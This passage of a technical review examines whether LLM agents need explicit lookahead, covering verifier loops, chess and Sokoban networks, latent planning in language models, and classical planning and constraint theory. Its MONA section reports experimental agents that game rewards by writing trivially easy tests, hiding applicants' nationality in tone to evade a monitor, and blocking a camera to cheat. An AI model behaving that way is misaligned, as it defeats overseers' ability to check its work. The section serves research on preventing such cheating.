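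Papers have since reported much higher ALFWorld scores for trained policies. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) had already reported that GRPO, a widely used training method, scored 77.6%, level with FLARE. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 90.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports 96.3% for one with 7 billion.

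The test conditions differ, so these scores don't support a precise ranking of the methods. The trained models also had ALFWorld tasks in their training, whereas FLARE used GPT-4o-mini unmodified. Search at run time may still be worthwhile in an environment where nobody has been able to train an agent. But the scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that a policy without explicit lookahead at run time must make early, irreversible errors on such tasks.

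The choice of models also limits the argument. For the knowledge-graph questions, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of LLaMA 3.1, all from 2024 and none a reasoning model. A greedy policy is a plausible description of a model that names its next action after a sentence or two, but much less plausible for one that first writes several pages comparing alternatives.

### Language models propose and verifiers check

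Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) agree that an agent needs to examine a course of action before committing to it, but doubt that a language model can do this. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they describe language models as broad but unreliable sources of knowledge. They propose that the model suggest plans, which it can do for nearly anything, and that an external program that encodes the rules check whether each plan works.

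In the LLM-Modulo framework, the model writes a complete candidate plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether the plan stays within budget. Soft critics assess style and preference, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until all the hard critics approve. For formal planning problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a standard program that checks a plan against a description of the domain.

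Any plan that leaves this loop is correct according to the domain description, even if the model guessed it. But the loop is not guaranteed to find a plan. Some critics can propose changes as well as flag problems, but success still depends on the model generating the right candidates. In Blocks World, the general version of Sussman's puzzle, the approach solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds. Disguising the names of the actions and objects reduced the figure to about 10%, because the model rarely came up with a plausible candidate.

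Unlike the local constraints discussed so far, the critics examine a whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. In Sussman's puzzle, a check on a single step would allow putting B onto C, because the move is legal and achieves half of the goal. A critic that runs through the complete plan can detect that A never ends up on B. However, somebody has to supply a description of the domain. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can draft this description for people to correct. That works better for a warehouse than for a company whose rules nobody has fully written down.

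They also warn against confusing acting with planning. Being able to call a tool does not ensure that a series of calls will lead to the desired result, and they suspect that many successful demonstrations take place in environments where mistakes do little damage. Their example is ALFWorld, which they describe as largely "ergodic", meaning that an agent can generally get back from wherever it ends up. Wang and colleagues, however, state that some plausible actions in ALFWorld lead to irreversible dead ends. Both may be right if most mistakes are reversible and a few are not, but the more forgiving the game is, the less we can learn from it about the need for lookahead.

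The sharpest disagreement is over FLARE's judge. Kambhampati and colleagues hold that language models can't reliably verify plans, including their own, which would mean that FLARE has no reliable way to tell good futures from bad ones. They report graph-colouring experiments in which a model that criticised its own answers did worse than one that gave its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and moved on to wrong ones. They object similarly to Tree of Thoughts, arguing that any guarantee it offers comes from an external check.

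In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim about verification. They asked a model to write a plan and then check it action by action, noting whether each action's preconditions held and writing down the resulting state. If the model found a fault, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its context. In Blocks World problems with three to five blocks, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% without an external verifier. Taking a majority vote over five critiques brought the result close to what the model achieved with a perfect checker.

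This is a strong reply for tasks with explicit rules. The prompt contained every action's preconditions and effects, so the model could verify a plan by repeatedly applying a short rule. A sequence of local checks can add up to lookahead if the agent performs them on imagined states before it acts. The method was less successful elsewhere. On a harder set of delivery problems, accuracy rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 model did not improve in Blocks World. Bohnet and colleagues also don't show that a model can judge plans for tasks whose rules it has to guess.

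Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, challenge the claim that language models can't plan. Without tools or feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of their newly generated problems than the best conventional planner they tested. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that spends the same amount of time on every token can't be doing principled reasoning, since some problems need more computation than others. But a reasoning model can use more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more tokens and still solved nearly as many problems.

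This weakens the case against the models more than it weakens the case for external verification. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model isn't guaranteed to produce valid plans or to find a valid plan when one exists, and they used VAL to discard the invalid ones. An agent about to do something irreversible has good reason to check its plan in the same way wherever a verifier is available.

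A valid plan also does not prove that the model searched for it. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that, in Blocks World, the model often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the required towers. This strategy avoids the Sussman anomaly without comparing possible sequences of moves, though it can take more moves than necessary in larger problems.

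## The view that a step-by-step policy can contain its own planning

An agent that picks one action at a time, with no search procedure or written plan, may still be planning. Both views so far are based on the assumption that it is not. Training can give a policy good estimates of where each action leads, and a large network may also represent future steps internally while it produces the next one. In either case, the agent would look greedy from the outside even though its choices took the future into account.

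### Why a greedy agent can be optimal

The argument rests on an equation from Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Write V\*(s) for the most reward an agent can still collect from s, and Q\*(s, a) for the most it can collect if it starts with a. Then

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′)

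and V\*(s) is the largest value of Q\*(s, a) over all the available actions.

If the step score is exactly Q\*, a greedy agent's choice at step t is worth V\*(sₜ), so the equation gives r(sₜ, aₜ) = V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₊₁). Adding these rewards over a whole run cancels every intermediate value and leaves V\*(s₀) minus the value of the final state. That final value is zero because no reward remains, so the agent earns V\*(s₀), the best possible total, without simulating anything. In tasks with chance events, the same argument works with averages.

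However, choosing the move with the highest Q\* works only if the run ends. If the Towers of Hanoi gives a reward of 1 for finishing and no penalty for moves, every legal move has a Q\* of 1, because the player can still finish after any of them. A greedy agent could keep choosing among tied moves and never finish. A small penalty for each move solves the problem, because shorter routes then score higher.

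In the following example, an agent starts at S and can go to A or B. A leads straight to the end, while B leads to C or D.

| Move | Reward now | Most it can collect afterwards | Q\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S to A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| S to B | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| A to end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B to C | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B to D | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C to end | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D to end | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that picks the largest immediate reward goes to A and collects 5. An agent that picks the largest Q\* goes through B and C and collects 10, although it twice passes up a larger immediate reward. Whoever filled in the last column had to work backwards from the end, so the planning happened before the run.

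Suppose the agent's learned values are imperfect, and it scores S to A at 8 and S to B at 7. Both estimates are off by 3, and the agent walks into the trap again. In general, if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best action. Over H steps the loss is at most 2εH, which is a weak guarantee for a run of a thousand steps unless ε is tiny. Search can correct such errors. An agent that followed each route to the end and added up the true rewards would find totals of 5, 6 and 10, whatever its initial estimates.

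### Chess without search

Nobody can compute Q\* exactly for large tasks, but a network can learn to approximate it from the results of earlier searches. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this idea, which used chess. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave them about 15 billion estimates, each based on up to 50 milliseconds of search. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

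The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before, so it can't have done this by memorising.

The network played worse than engines that search. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299. Stockfish was rated 2711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, as it had when producing the training data, and 2935 when it could divide roughly the same total time freely among the moves. Under the usual rating formula, the 412-point gap between the network and the 50-millisecond version means the network would score only about 9% against it. Nearly doubling the network's size from 136 million parameters had raised its rating by just 40 points.

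Part of the gap is unrelated to search, since the network receives only the current position and can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier one. But Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, with and without its search. Its policy network alone was rated 2292, and 400 simulations per move raised the rating to 2858. The values and preferences in these networks were good enough to beat nearly all human players, but search still improved on them considerably.

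### Networks that look ahead internally

Reinforcement learning can produce foresight without the search that a chess engine performs. The agent completes many runs, and the training algorithm makes each action more or less likely according to all the reward that followed it. In the example above, going from S to B gets credit for the 9 that the agent collects two moves later. After enough training, the agent goes to B without evaluating C.

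A policy like that has stored the results of foresight. A network might also do something closer to planning, by computing future moves while choosing the current one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's policy network, with the external search removed. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

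The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change one square's numbers at a time. They altered a position slightly, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the numbers for a single square from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original position. If the output changes, the network must have been using information stored on that square.

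The square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example, strongly affected the network's choice of first move. Tampering with that square in one of the middle layers cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Tampering with the most sensitive other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, typically reduced it only to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. Cutting that one connection did more damage than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together. A simple classifier could read the second move's destination from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

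Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which lookahead should help, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it. They also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network compares alternatives and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied widely between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the lookahead in the same network. A plan inside a network may therefore have as little effect on the final action as the written plans that Oota and colleagues studied.

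Leela's policy network had learned from the search results of an earlier version, so it had examples of good planning to imitate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had no such examples. The agent learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone, with no built-in component for predicting what a move would do. Sokoban is a demanding test because one careless push can trap a box in the wrong corner and make the puzzle unsolvable.

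The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the agent's activations for each square, whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Across the board, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some change when the initial route doesn't work. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate.

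The causal test used levels with a short route and a long route to the goal. It added the pattern for "never go here" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The interventions worked less well in earlier layers, particularly for boxes.

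This is the best evidence that a step-by-step policy can contain a plan, because the plan controlled the agent's behaviour over a whole level. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker and comes from individual examples. The network's layout matches the board square by square, which makes planning easier to learn and to find. The agent also practised one puzzle for 250 million steps, unlike the general-purpose models that Qian and colleagues tested.

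### Do language models plan ahead?

The couplet about the rabbit comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word at the line break and injected a different one, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. The same intervention elsewhere in the text had no effect.

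Training a model only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, can still teach it to prepare a rhyme. The network can reuse what it computed at earlier tokens, and training adjusts those earlier computations to reduce later errors too. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) give two possible reasons why a model contains information about the future. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something for later tokens that doesn't help with the present one. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the present token also happen to help with later ones.

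To tell these apart, they trained some models "myopically", blocking the training signal from later errors to earlier computations. An ordinary model's advantage over a myopic one then measures pre-caching. They first tried an artificial task where the answer was a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs, which is much easier if the model computes each sine as its input arrives. The ordinary model's error was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

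On ordinary text, models the size of GPT-2 gained little from preparing ahead. The benefit grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. So models learn to prepare when the task demands it, but Wu and colleagues measured preparation of any kind, most of which need not involve a goal.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause the model both to produce the word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models worse at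 choosing "an", and boosting those features fivefold corrected many of the failures, even in medium-sized models.

That is planning one word ahead. With couplets, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it generally didn't choose the rhyme early. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. When the researchers replaced this sound with another, the model often switched to the new rhyme, but the words it wrote before the rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because a model that trains on its own output has to continue from its own earlier choices.

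Their couplet result also affects how to interpret other experiments. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change a model's rhyme, or its answer to a question, across many models. In the same year Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three model families and could read the coming rhyme from the network at the line break, more clearly in larger models. Yet when they replaced the activations there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. A readable rhyme may be a record of the line the model has just written, and steering may add a signal that the model would not otherwise have used. Replacing the existing activations is a better test of whether the model relies on them.

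Another small example, from programming, is closer to what agents do. Nainani and colleagues gave a model the start of a function for forming the largest possible number from some digits. A feature promoting the word "sort" was active before the model wrote the command that sorts the digits. When they suppressed the feature, the model left out the sorting and began by setting the maximum to zero. The early feature therefore influenced which method the model used, though only within a few lines of code.

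### How many steps fit into one pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far ahead a model can work without writing anything down. The task used star-shaped graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. Given the list of connections and one endpoint, the model must name the first node on the path to that endpoint. Nothing near the centre shows which path is correct, so the model has to trace the whole path internally. In training it received only the correct answer, with no guidance on the steps in between.

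| Model and conditions | Longest path with results above chance |
| --- | --- |
| Small transformer trained only on this task | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o after extra training on this task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Best retrained models on longer paths than they had trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the path | 20, the longest tried |

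"Above chance" is a generous standard, because a model can meet it and still get many answers wrong. The limit seems to come mostly from the difficulty of discovering the method. Models failed when trained directly on six-step paths, but models that had learned from five-step paths could then solve some with eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mix of short and long problems.

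A star graph has no hints along the way, but most practical tasks do, so these numbers aren't an upper limit on useful foresight. Still, other work points to a short range. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models' internal states as they wrote out their reasoning and found that these states mostly supported the next few steps rather than the whole route. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the range depends on the task and that models also keep information about correct continuations they don't use.

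Seven or eight internal steps would be plenty for the Sussman anomaly, but not for organising 900 tool calls. Longer foresight has to come from habits the policy learned in training or from text the model writes and rereads. An agent can also easily lose a plan that exists only in the network's activations. When the harness replaces the record with a summary, the model has to recompute everything from the new text, and any intention it never wrote down may be gone.

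### Foresight from an overseer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns to anticipate whatever brings reward later, and this can include cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to prevent cheating that takes several steps by changing where the foresight comes from. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training favours actions with a high r(s, a) + V(s′), where later results determine V. MONA instead favours actions with a high value of

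r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what actually happens. The training is greedy, and any foresight it teaches comes from the overseer.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so bad code earned a high reward. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

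In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision based on the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent learned to pass the information on through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

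The third experiment allowed longer sequences on a small grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both, while the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgement, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to perform well. With moderate noise, an agent could still do the task without cheating.

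To prevent cheating, the overseer's approval had to be independent of outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the decision. The agent soon learned to influence the copy, and the cheating returned.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to recognise its value. In the example above, if the overseer thinks C is worth 3 instead of 9, the agent goes from B to D and collects 6 in total. The 9 at C never changes what it learns to do at B. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers.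 The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is the better first response.

The language-model experiments had only two steps each, so we can't infer from them whether an agent trained this way would stay coherent for hundreds. But they show that a model trained on a purely local signal can learn to prepare sensibly for a later step if someone with foresight supplies the signal.

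### Where the three views disagree

A good long run needs information about the future, and the disagreement is largely about when that information has to enter. Designers can put it into rules beforehand, a search can produce it during the run, or training can store it in the policy. Which of these is enough depends on several questions that the evidence so far leaves open:

- How many real tasks resemble block stacking, where a short rule always finds a useful next step and no mistake is final? If most do, local rules will go a long way. The case for explicit lookahead needs traps to be common and hard for a trained policy to recognise.
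- How much can a filter guarantee? Legal moves alone did not make the random Hanoi player purposeful. The building robots never reached a dead end, but only because a compiler had checked the whole design first.
- Do small errors grow or get corrected? The bound of 2εH allows them to add up, and imitation learning has bounds of its own. Someone who trusts local checks expects feedback to catch most errors before they spread.
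- Does writing a plan improve an agent's actions? If strong policies already plan internally, written plans should matter less as models improve. The star-graph results point the other way, since writing extended the models' range from eight steps to at least twenty.
- What happens after thousands of steps? Internal foresight has so far shown up over a few words, a few chess moves or one Sokoban level. Beyond that range, an agent needs either an environment that keeps correcting it or a plan that outlasts its context.

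## Which problems can be solved step by step without search

Suppose an agent has to colour a map red and blue so that no two neighbouring regions match. On a chain of three regions, it can start at one end and alternate colours, and it will never have to undo a choice. If it colours the two end regions first, though, it may make one red and the other blue, which breaks no rule but leaves no colour for the middle region. On a triangle, where all three regions touch each other, the agent can colour any two regions correctly but never all three.

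In both the block-stacking rules and the building robots, an agent could safely treat local choices as final. Research on constraints and on planning has shown more generally when this is possible and how much search an agent needs when it isn't.

### Local checks and complete solutions

A constraint network consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can occur together. On the map, the variables are the regions, the values are the colours, and every border is a constraint between two regions. Eugene Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) gives a condition under which an agent can solve such a network without backtracking (undoing earlier choices).

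The condition depends on the network's width, which measures how densely its regions are connected. For any ordering of the regions, the width is the largest number of neighbours that come before a single region. The width of the network is the smallest width that any ordering achieves. A chain has width 1 and a triangle has width 2.

Whether the agent needs to search also depends on how consistent the network is. A network is strongly k-consistent if, after any valid choice for fewer than k variables, every other variable still has a value that fits. Freuder proved that if k is greater than the width, an agent that follows the best order never has to backtrack, because each new variable has at most k − 1 earlier neighbours and some value always fits them all. With two colours, the chain is strongly 2-consistent, which is enough because its width is 1. The triangle would have to be strongly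 3-consistent, but it isn't, because once one region is red and another is blue, no colour is left for the third.

*From local to global consistency* (Dechter, 1992) gives a condition under which variables can be assigned in any order without backtracking. If each variable has at most k values and each constraint involves at most r variables, strong consistency at level k(r − 1) + 1 guarantees that every valid partial choice extends to a complete solution. For constraints between pairs, the level is k + 1. If no value worked for the next variable, each of its k values would conflict with some earlier choice, so at most k earlier choices would rule out all the values. But strong (k + 1)-consistency guarantees that any k or fewer valid choices leave at least one value for the next variable.

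For two colours the required level is 3. The chain falls short of it because its ends can be given different colours, but a designer can fix this by adding a constraint that the ends must match. The agent can then colour the chain in any order without making a mistake. Dechter shows that when variables have two values and constraints apply to pairs, a designer only ever needs to add more constraints between pairs, and the work grows with the cube of the number of variables.

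These small additions can reveal a fault that no small part of the map contains. In a ring of 101 regions, any 100 have a valid two-colouring but the whole ring has none. Regions 1 and 3 must match, and so must 3 and 5. An agent that continues around the ring finds that 1 and 101 must match, which is impossible because they are neighbours. Each inference involves only three regions, but the agent keeps the results, so its conclusion covers the whole ring.

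Colouring a map with three colours is much harder. The required level is 4, and a map meets it without additions only if no region has more than two neighbours. Otherwise the designer may have to add constraints that each involve three regions, which raises the required level to 7, and another round of additions may raise it to 16. Eventually, preparing the network for step-by-step choice can become as hard as solving it.

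The tiles devised by the mathematician Roger Penrose also show that local rules can be enough to check a finished structure, and to fix its overall order, without providing a safe way to build it. One version uses two shapes, with markings that have to match where tiles touch. These rules apply only to adjacent tiles, yet any complete covering of the plane that follows them never repeats periodically. Someone who lays one tile at a time can obey every rule and still reach a gap that no tile fits.

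### Subgoals that stay achieved

In planning, the agent's own actions can also undo what it has already achieved. Richard Korf, a computer scientist, introduced the idea of serialisable subgoals. Subgoals are serialisable if there is an order in which the agent can always achieve them one after another without undoing an earlier one.

The two subgoals of the Sussman anomaly are not serialisable, but they become serialisable if the agent must first put C on the table. A designer can therefore sometimes remove the need for lookahead by adding one well-chosen subgoal.

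The 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube is harder to solve step by step, because every method that Korf knew breaks some subgoals along the way. He therefore searched for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that may disturb earlier subgoals but restore them by the end. An agent that treats each sequence as one step can then solve the cube one subgoal at a time. Whether a task needs lookahead thus depends partly on the size of a step.

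*Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a set of tutorial slides that draws on Korf's work, defines a stricter property. Two subgoals are trivially serialisable if every partial plan for either can be extended into a plan for both. This depends on how much the planner commits to. A partial plan that includes putting B on C at some point leaves room for other steps before and after, while one that fixes each move in order does not. The slides recommend choosing the planner that commits most, provided that most problems remain trivially serialisable for it. An agent that acts as it goes is an extreme case of commitment, because it carries out each decision before making the next.

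### A step score tested on thirty domains

A useful step score has to guide the agent between subgoals as well as count them. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011; first published in 2005) studied one of the most successful scores in planning. A state's score is the length of the shortest plan from that state to the goal if actions never made anything false, and lower is better. Under this assumption, a truck is still at its old location after it drives to a new one. Computing the score already involves a simplified form of lookahead.

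Hoffmann examined 30 standard planning domains, including all those from the first four international planning competitions. A domain here is a family of problems with the same rules, such as all block-stacking problems. He looked for three kinds of trouble:

- A dead end can have a finite score, so that the agent doesn't recognise it. This never happens in 24 of the domains.
- In a local minimum, the agent has to accept a worse score before it can reach a better one. In 17 of those 24 domains, a way out always exists within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem is. Thirteen of them have no local minima at all.
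- On a flat stretch, the agent has to move between equally good states before it can improve. In 12 of those 17 domains, it can leave every flat stretch within a fixed number of steps too.

In the 12 best-behaved domains, short searches are enough. A planner called FF searches outwards from the current state until it finds one with a better score, commits to it and searches again from there. Since the depth of each search has a fixed limit, the total effort grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In one domain, a simplified travelling-salesman problem, the agent doesn't need these searches. The score is the number of places still to visit, and the agent can go directly from any place to any other, so some move always lowers the score.

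Hoffmann's proofs assume that the planner has the exact score, which is NP-hard to compute (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described below). FF uses an approximation that provably behaves the same on dead ends. In Hoffmann's experiments, the approximation also preserved most of the other good properties in many domains.

Two of his examples show how the score can mislead. In the first, block B stands on block A, and a robot arm holds block C. The goal is to have B on the table and C on B. The robot has to put C down first, which raises the score from 3 to 4. Stacking C on B straight away leaves the score at 3, because under the pretence C still counts as being on B after the robot lifts it off to free B. In reality, the robot would then have to put C back.

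The other example has a van with two parcels on board and a one-way road to each of two destinations. A longer two-way route with n sections also joins the destinations. At the start the score is 4, for two drives and two deliveries, because under the pretence the van never has to leave the start. Once the van actually drives to one destination, the score jumps to n + 2. With n = 100, a greedy agent would keep unloading and reloading a parcel forever, and the score first falls below 4 after 100 correct actions. The van can always finish the job as long as it doesn't leave a parcel at the start, but an agent that relies on this score and looks only ten steps ahead will never set off.

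### How much a search has to keep track of

Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012), in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, measured how much search a problem needs without relying on a score. Their "width", which is different from Freuder's, is the number of facts a search has to consider together to find a shortest plan.

The measure is based on a search procedure called IW(k), for "iterated width". It explores all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on, but discards any state that contains nothing new. IW(1) keeps a state only if some fact is true there for the first time in the search. IW(2) also keeps a state if some pair of facts is true together for the first time. With N possible facts, IW(k) explores from at most Nᵏ states. For 100 facts, the limit is 100 states for IW(1) and 10,000 for IW(2).

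Suppose a robot arm has to clear a block that has others on top of it. The arm picks up the top block, puts it on the table, and repeats this until the lower block is clear. Each action makes a single new fact true, such as "the arm is holding the second block", so IW(1) keeps the whole route and the problem has width 1.

Putting block x on block y is harder if both are covered and in different piles. The shortest plans pass through a state in which x and y are both clear. By then the search has already generated states with x clear and others with y clear, so this state contains no new fact and IW(1) can discard it. IW(2) keeps it because the pair of facts is new, so the problem has width 2.

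Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, define width using sets of fact combinations. At least one combination in the set must be true at the start, and every shortest plan for a combination in the set must either be a shortest plan for the whole problem or become one for another combination in the set when the agent adds one action. The width is the smallest k for which such a set exists with at most k facts in each combination. IW(k) finds a shortest plan for any problem whose width is at most k. Bonet and Geffner set the width of a problem that needs at most one action to 0.

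Lipovetzky and Geffner split the problems from many competition domains into 37,921 single-goal problems and recorded the smallest k for which IW(k) found a plan for each. The results differ between domains, as six of them show.

| Domain | Goal | k = 1 | k = 2 | k above 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisitAll | Reach a cell on a grid | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gripper | Carry a ball to another room | 0% | 100% | 0% |
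| Blocks World | Place one block | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Sokoban | Push a box to a target | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Tidybot | Put away a household object | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Barman | Prepare a drink | 9% | 0% | 91% |

Averaged over all the domains, 88% of the problems needed a k of 1 or 2. The procedure, which tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, solved 34,627 problems within the time and memory limits, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762. However, more than half of the problems came from VisitAll, where all of them were easy. Without that domain, the procedure's success rate falls from 91% to about 79%, which is still high for a search that uses the goal only to check whether it has been reached.

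When a problem has many goals, the width can grow without limit. For example, to find a shortest plan for delivering parcels, the search has to keep track of every parcel already delivered, however many there are. Dividing the problem into subgoals avoids this growth. Bonet and Geffner's example is an agent that moves on a grid and can carry one parcel at a time.

| Subgoals the designer supplies | Width with one parcel | Width with any number of parcels |
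| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | Unlimited |
| Pick up a parcel | 1 | Unlimited |
| Deliver one more parcel | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up a parcel, then deliver it | 1 | 1 |
| The same, and get closer to the parcel or the target with every move | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every subgoal is one action away, so the agent doesn't need to search. Bonet and Geffner prove that, in general, a step-by-step policy that solves a class of problems is the same thing as a set of such subgoals, which have width 0. A local rule and a full search are therefore two ends of one scale, and a designer can move an agent towards the local rule by supplying subgoals that are closer together. An agent with good subgoals might need only a little lookahead between them.

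The agent still has to be able to commit to each subgoal. Lipovetzky and Geffner built a planner that uses IW to satisfy one more part of the goal at a time and never revisits an earlier choice. It solved all 50 of their Blocks World problems, and its plans were on average less than half as long as those of a standard heuristic search. But it solved only one of 20 Barman problems, and the researchers point out that it can commit to a state from which the rest of the goal cannot be reached. *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (2021) notes that the method also fails when a single part of the goal has a large width.

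### The limit from complexity theory

No efficient step rule is likely to work for every task. The argument uses two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, so that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

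Deciding whether a task has a plan of polynomial length is NP-complete. More exactly, for a fixed polynomial p with p(n) at least n, the problem is to decide whether a task whose description has length n has a plan of at most p(n) steps. The problem is in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed plan by following its steps. It is NP-hard because colouring a map with three colours, a standard NP-complete problem, can be turned into a planning task. Each action gives an uncoloured region a colour that none of its neighbours has. A map with m regions has a plan exactly when it has a valid colouring, and the plan takes m steps.

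Suppose that some rule chooses each action in polynomial time and always reaches the goal if a plan exists. On the colouring task, its run ends after at most m steps, since no action removes a colour. Running the rule once and checking whether it reaches the goal would then decide in polynomial time whether a map has a three-colouring, which would imply that P = NP. For tasks with longer runs, the argument also requires the rule to finish within a polynomial number of steps. The Hanoi rule, for example, chooses each move quickly, but the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks.

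This limit also applies to explicit planning when the total computation is polynomial, because an agent that writes plans or simulates futures before each action is still following a step rule. Search has an advantage on the hardest tasks only if the agent can run for exponential time. The argument also applies only to a rule that never fails on any task. A rule could still solve all the tasks of a particular kind, or most of the tasks that people want done.

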